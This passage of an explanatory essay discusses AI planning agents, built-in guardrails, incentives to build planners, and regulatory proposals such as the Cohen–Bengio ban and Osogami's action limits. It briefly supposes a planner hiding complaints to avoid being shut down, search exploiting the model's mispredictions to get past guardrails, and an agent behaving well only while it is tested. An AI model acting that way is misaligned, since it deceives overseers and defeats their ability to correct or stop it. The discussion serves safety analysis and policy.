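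Designers could write safety rules into the fixed part. A kitchen robot, for example, might reject any movement that brings a knife within a metre of a person. LeCun contrasts this with language models, which learn from examples to avoid harmful answers and may still give them when a user finds the right wording. A planner with built-in rules checks them every time it plans, and a user couldn't get around them by rewording a request.

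This is an advantage when designers can define the harm precisely and the world model predicts it well. The distance between a knife and a person is fairly easy to measure, but "don't undermine the owner's authority" is much harder to turn into a number. A rule that the owner must always be able to enter the building would stop the workshop planner from changing the locks, but the planner might still hide the complaints that would lead him to close the workshop.

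The guardrails also depend on predictions. The planner rejects movements that it predicts will bring the knife too close to someone, so a search through many movements may favour ones where the model wrongly predicts that nobody is nearby.

### Why developers may build planners anyway

None of these designs would help much if companies built unrestricted planners instead. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to do so, and in 2021 he put the probability of such incentives at about 80%, assuming that building these systems was possible and affordable.

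The most obvious reason is that planners are useful. Running a company or a long research project means pursuing a result while circumstances change. A system that can do this needs to predict the effects of its actions, and it will often do better if it understands its own place in the world. AI companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so this reason has become stronger since Carlsmith wrote.

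Planners may also be the easiest systems to build with current techniques. Training one general agent on many tasks and then adapting it could cost less than building a separate system for each. This would weaken Drexler's approach most, because it depends on specialised services remaining competitive.

Finally, planning may emerge as a by-product of other abilities, such as predicting what generals or executives will do. In a small example, Leela's chess network gained some ability to look ahead from being trained to match a planner's moves. But looking ahead to predict a chess move is different from choosing predictions for their effects on people, which Scientist AI's training aims to avoid.

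Carlsmith's reasons don't show that planners will replace everything else. Many tasks, such as translating a manual, don't require long-term planning, and a company that has lost control of one agent may pay more for a limited one. The incentives are strongest for tasks whose results depend on acting quickly over long periods, which are also the hardest tasks for humans to oversee.

### Legal limits on planning

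Governments could change these incentives by restricting planners directly. In Science in 2024, Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed banning sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, partly because such agents are hard to test. A capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so a developer might be unable to show that the agent was safe.

Regulators would have to decide which agents count as dangerously capable without waiting for a disaster. The proposal would cover any long-term planning agent whose developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the only specific measure the proposal suggests is the computing power used in training.

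The EU's AI Act already uses this measure for a different purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on the developer. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10^25, four times the threshold.

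Osogami objects that agents increasingly gain ability from the computing they do after training, such as searching through many possible plans. Regulators would also struggle to measure this computing. An agent may save results for later use, and many copies may work in parallel, so it is often unclear where one run ends and another begins.

He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100, then raise the limit gradually as evidence accumulates. An agent's developer can count its actions even when nobody can observe all their effects.

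However, an agent's good record on short sequences may be little evidence of how it will behave on slightly longer ones. The workshop planner never buys a second machine when it has three days or fewer, but it buys one immediately when it has five. A regulator who had watched it only on the shorter jobs would have no reason to expect this. Similarly, a harmful plan might become worthwhile only when the agent had enough time to finish it.

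Developers could also dispute what counts as one action, since a single command can start a program that runs for weeks. Human involvement may provide very little oversight if people approve almost everything, as the testers did when Claude Code showed them dangerous commands. Osogami's limit would work best if regulators also set standards for what counts as an action or a review.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists long-horizon planning among the model capabilities that companies should consider when they look for large-scale risks, along with acting autonomously and evading human oversight. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must also assess the risk of losing control of them. But signing is voluntary, and the code doesn't ban long-horizon planning or limit how far ahead a model may plan.
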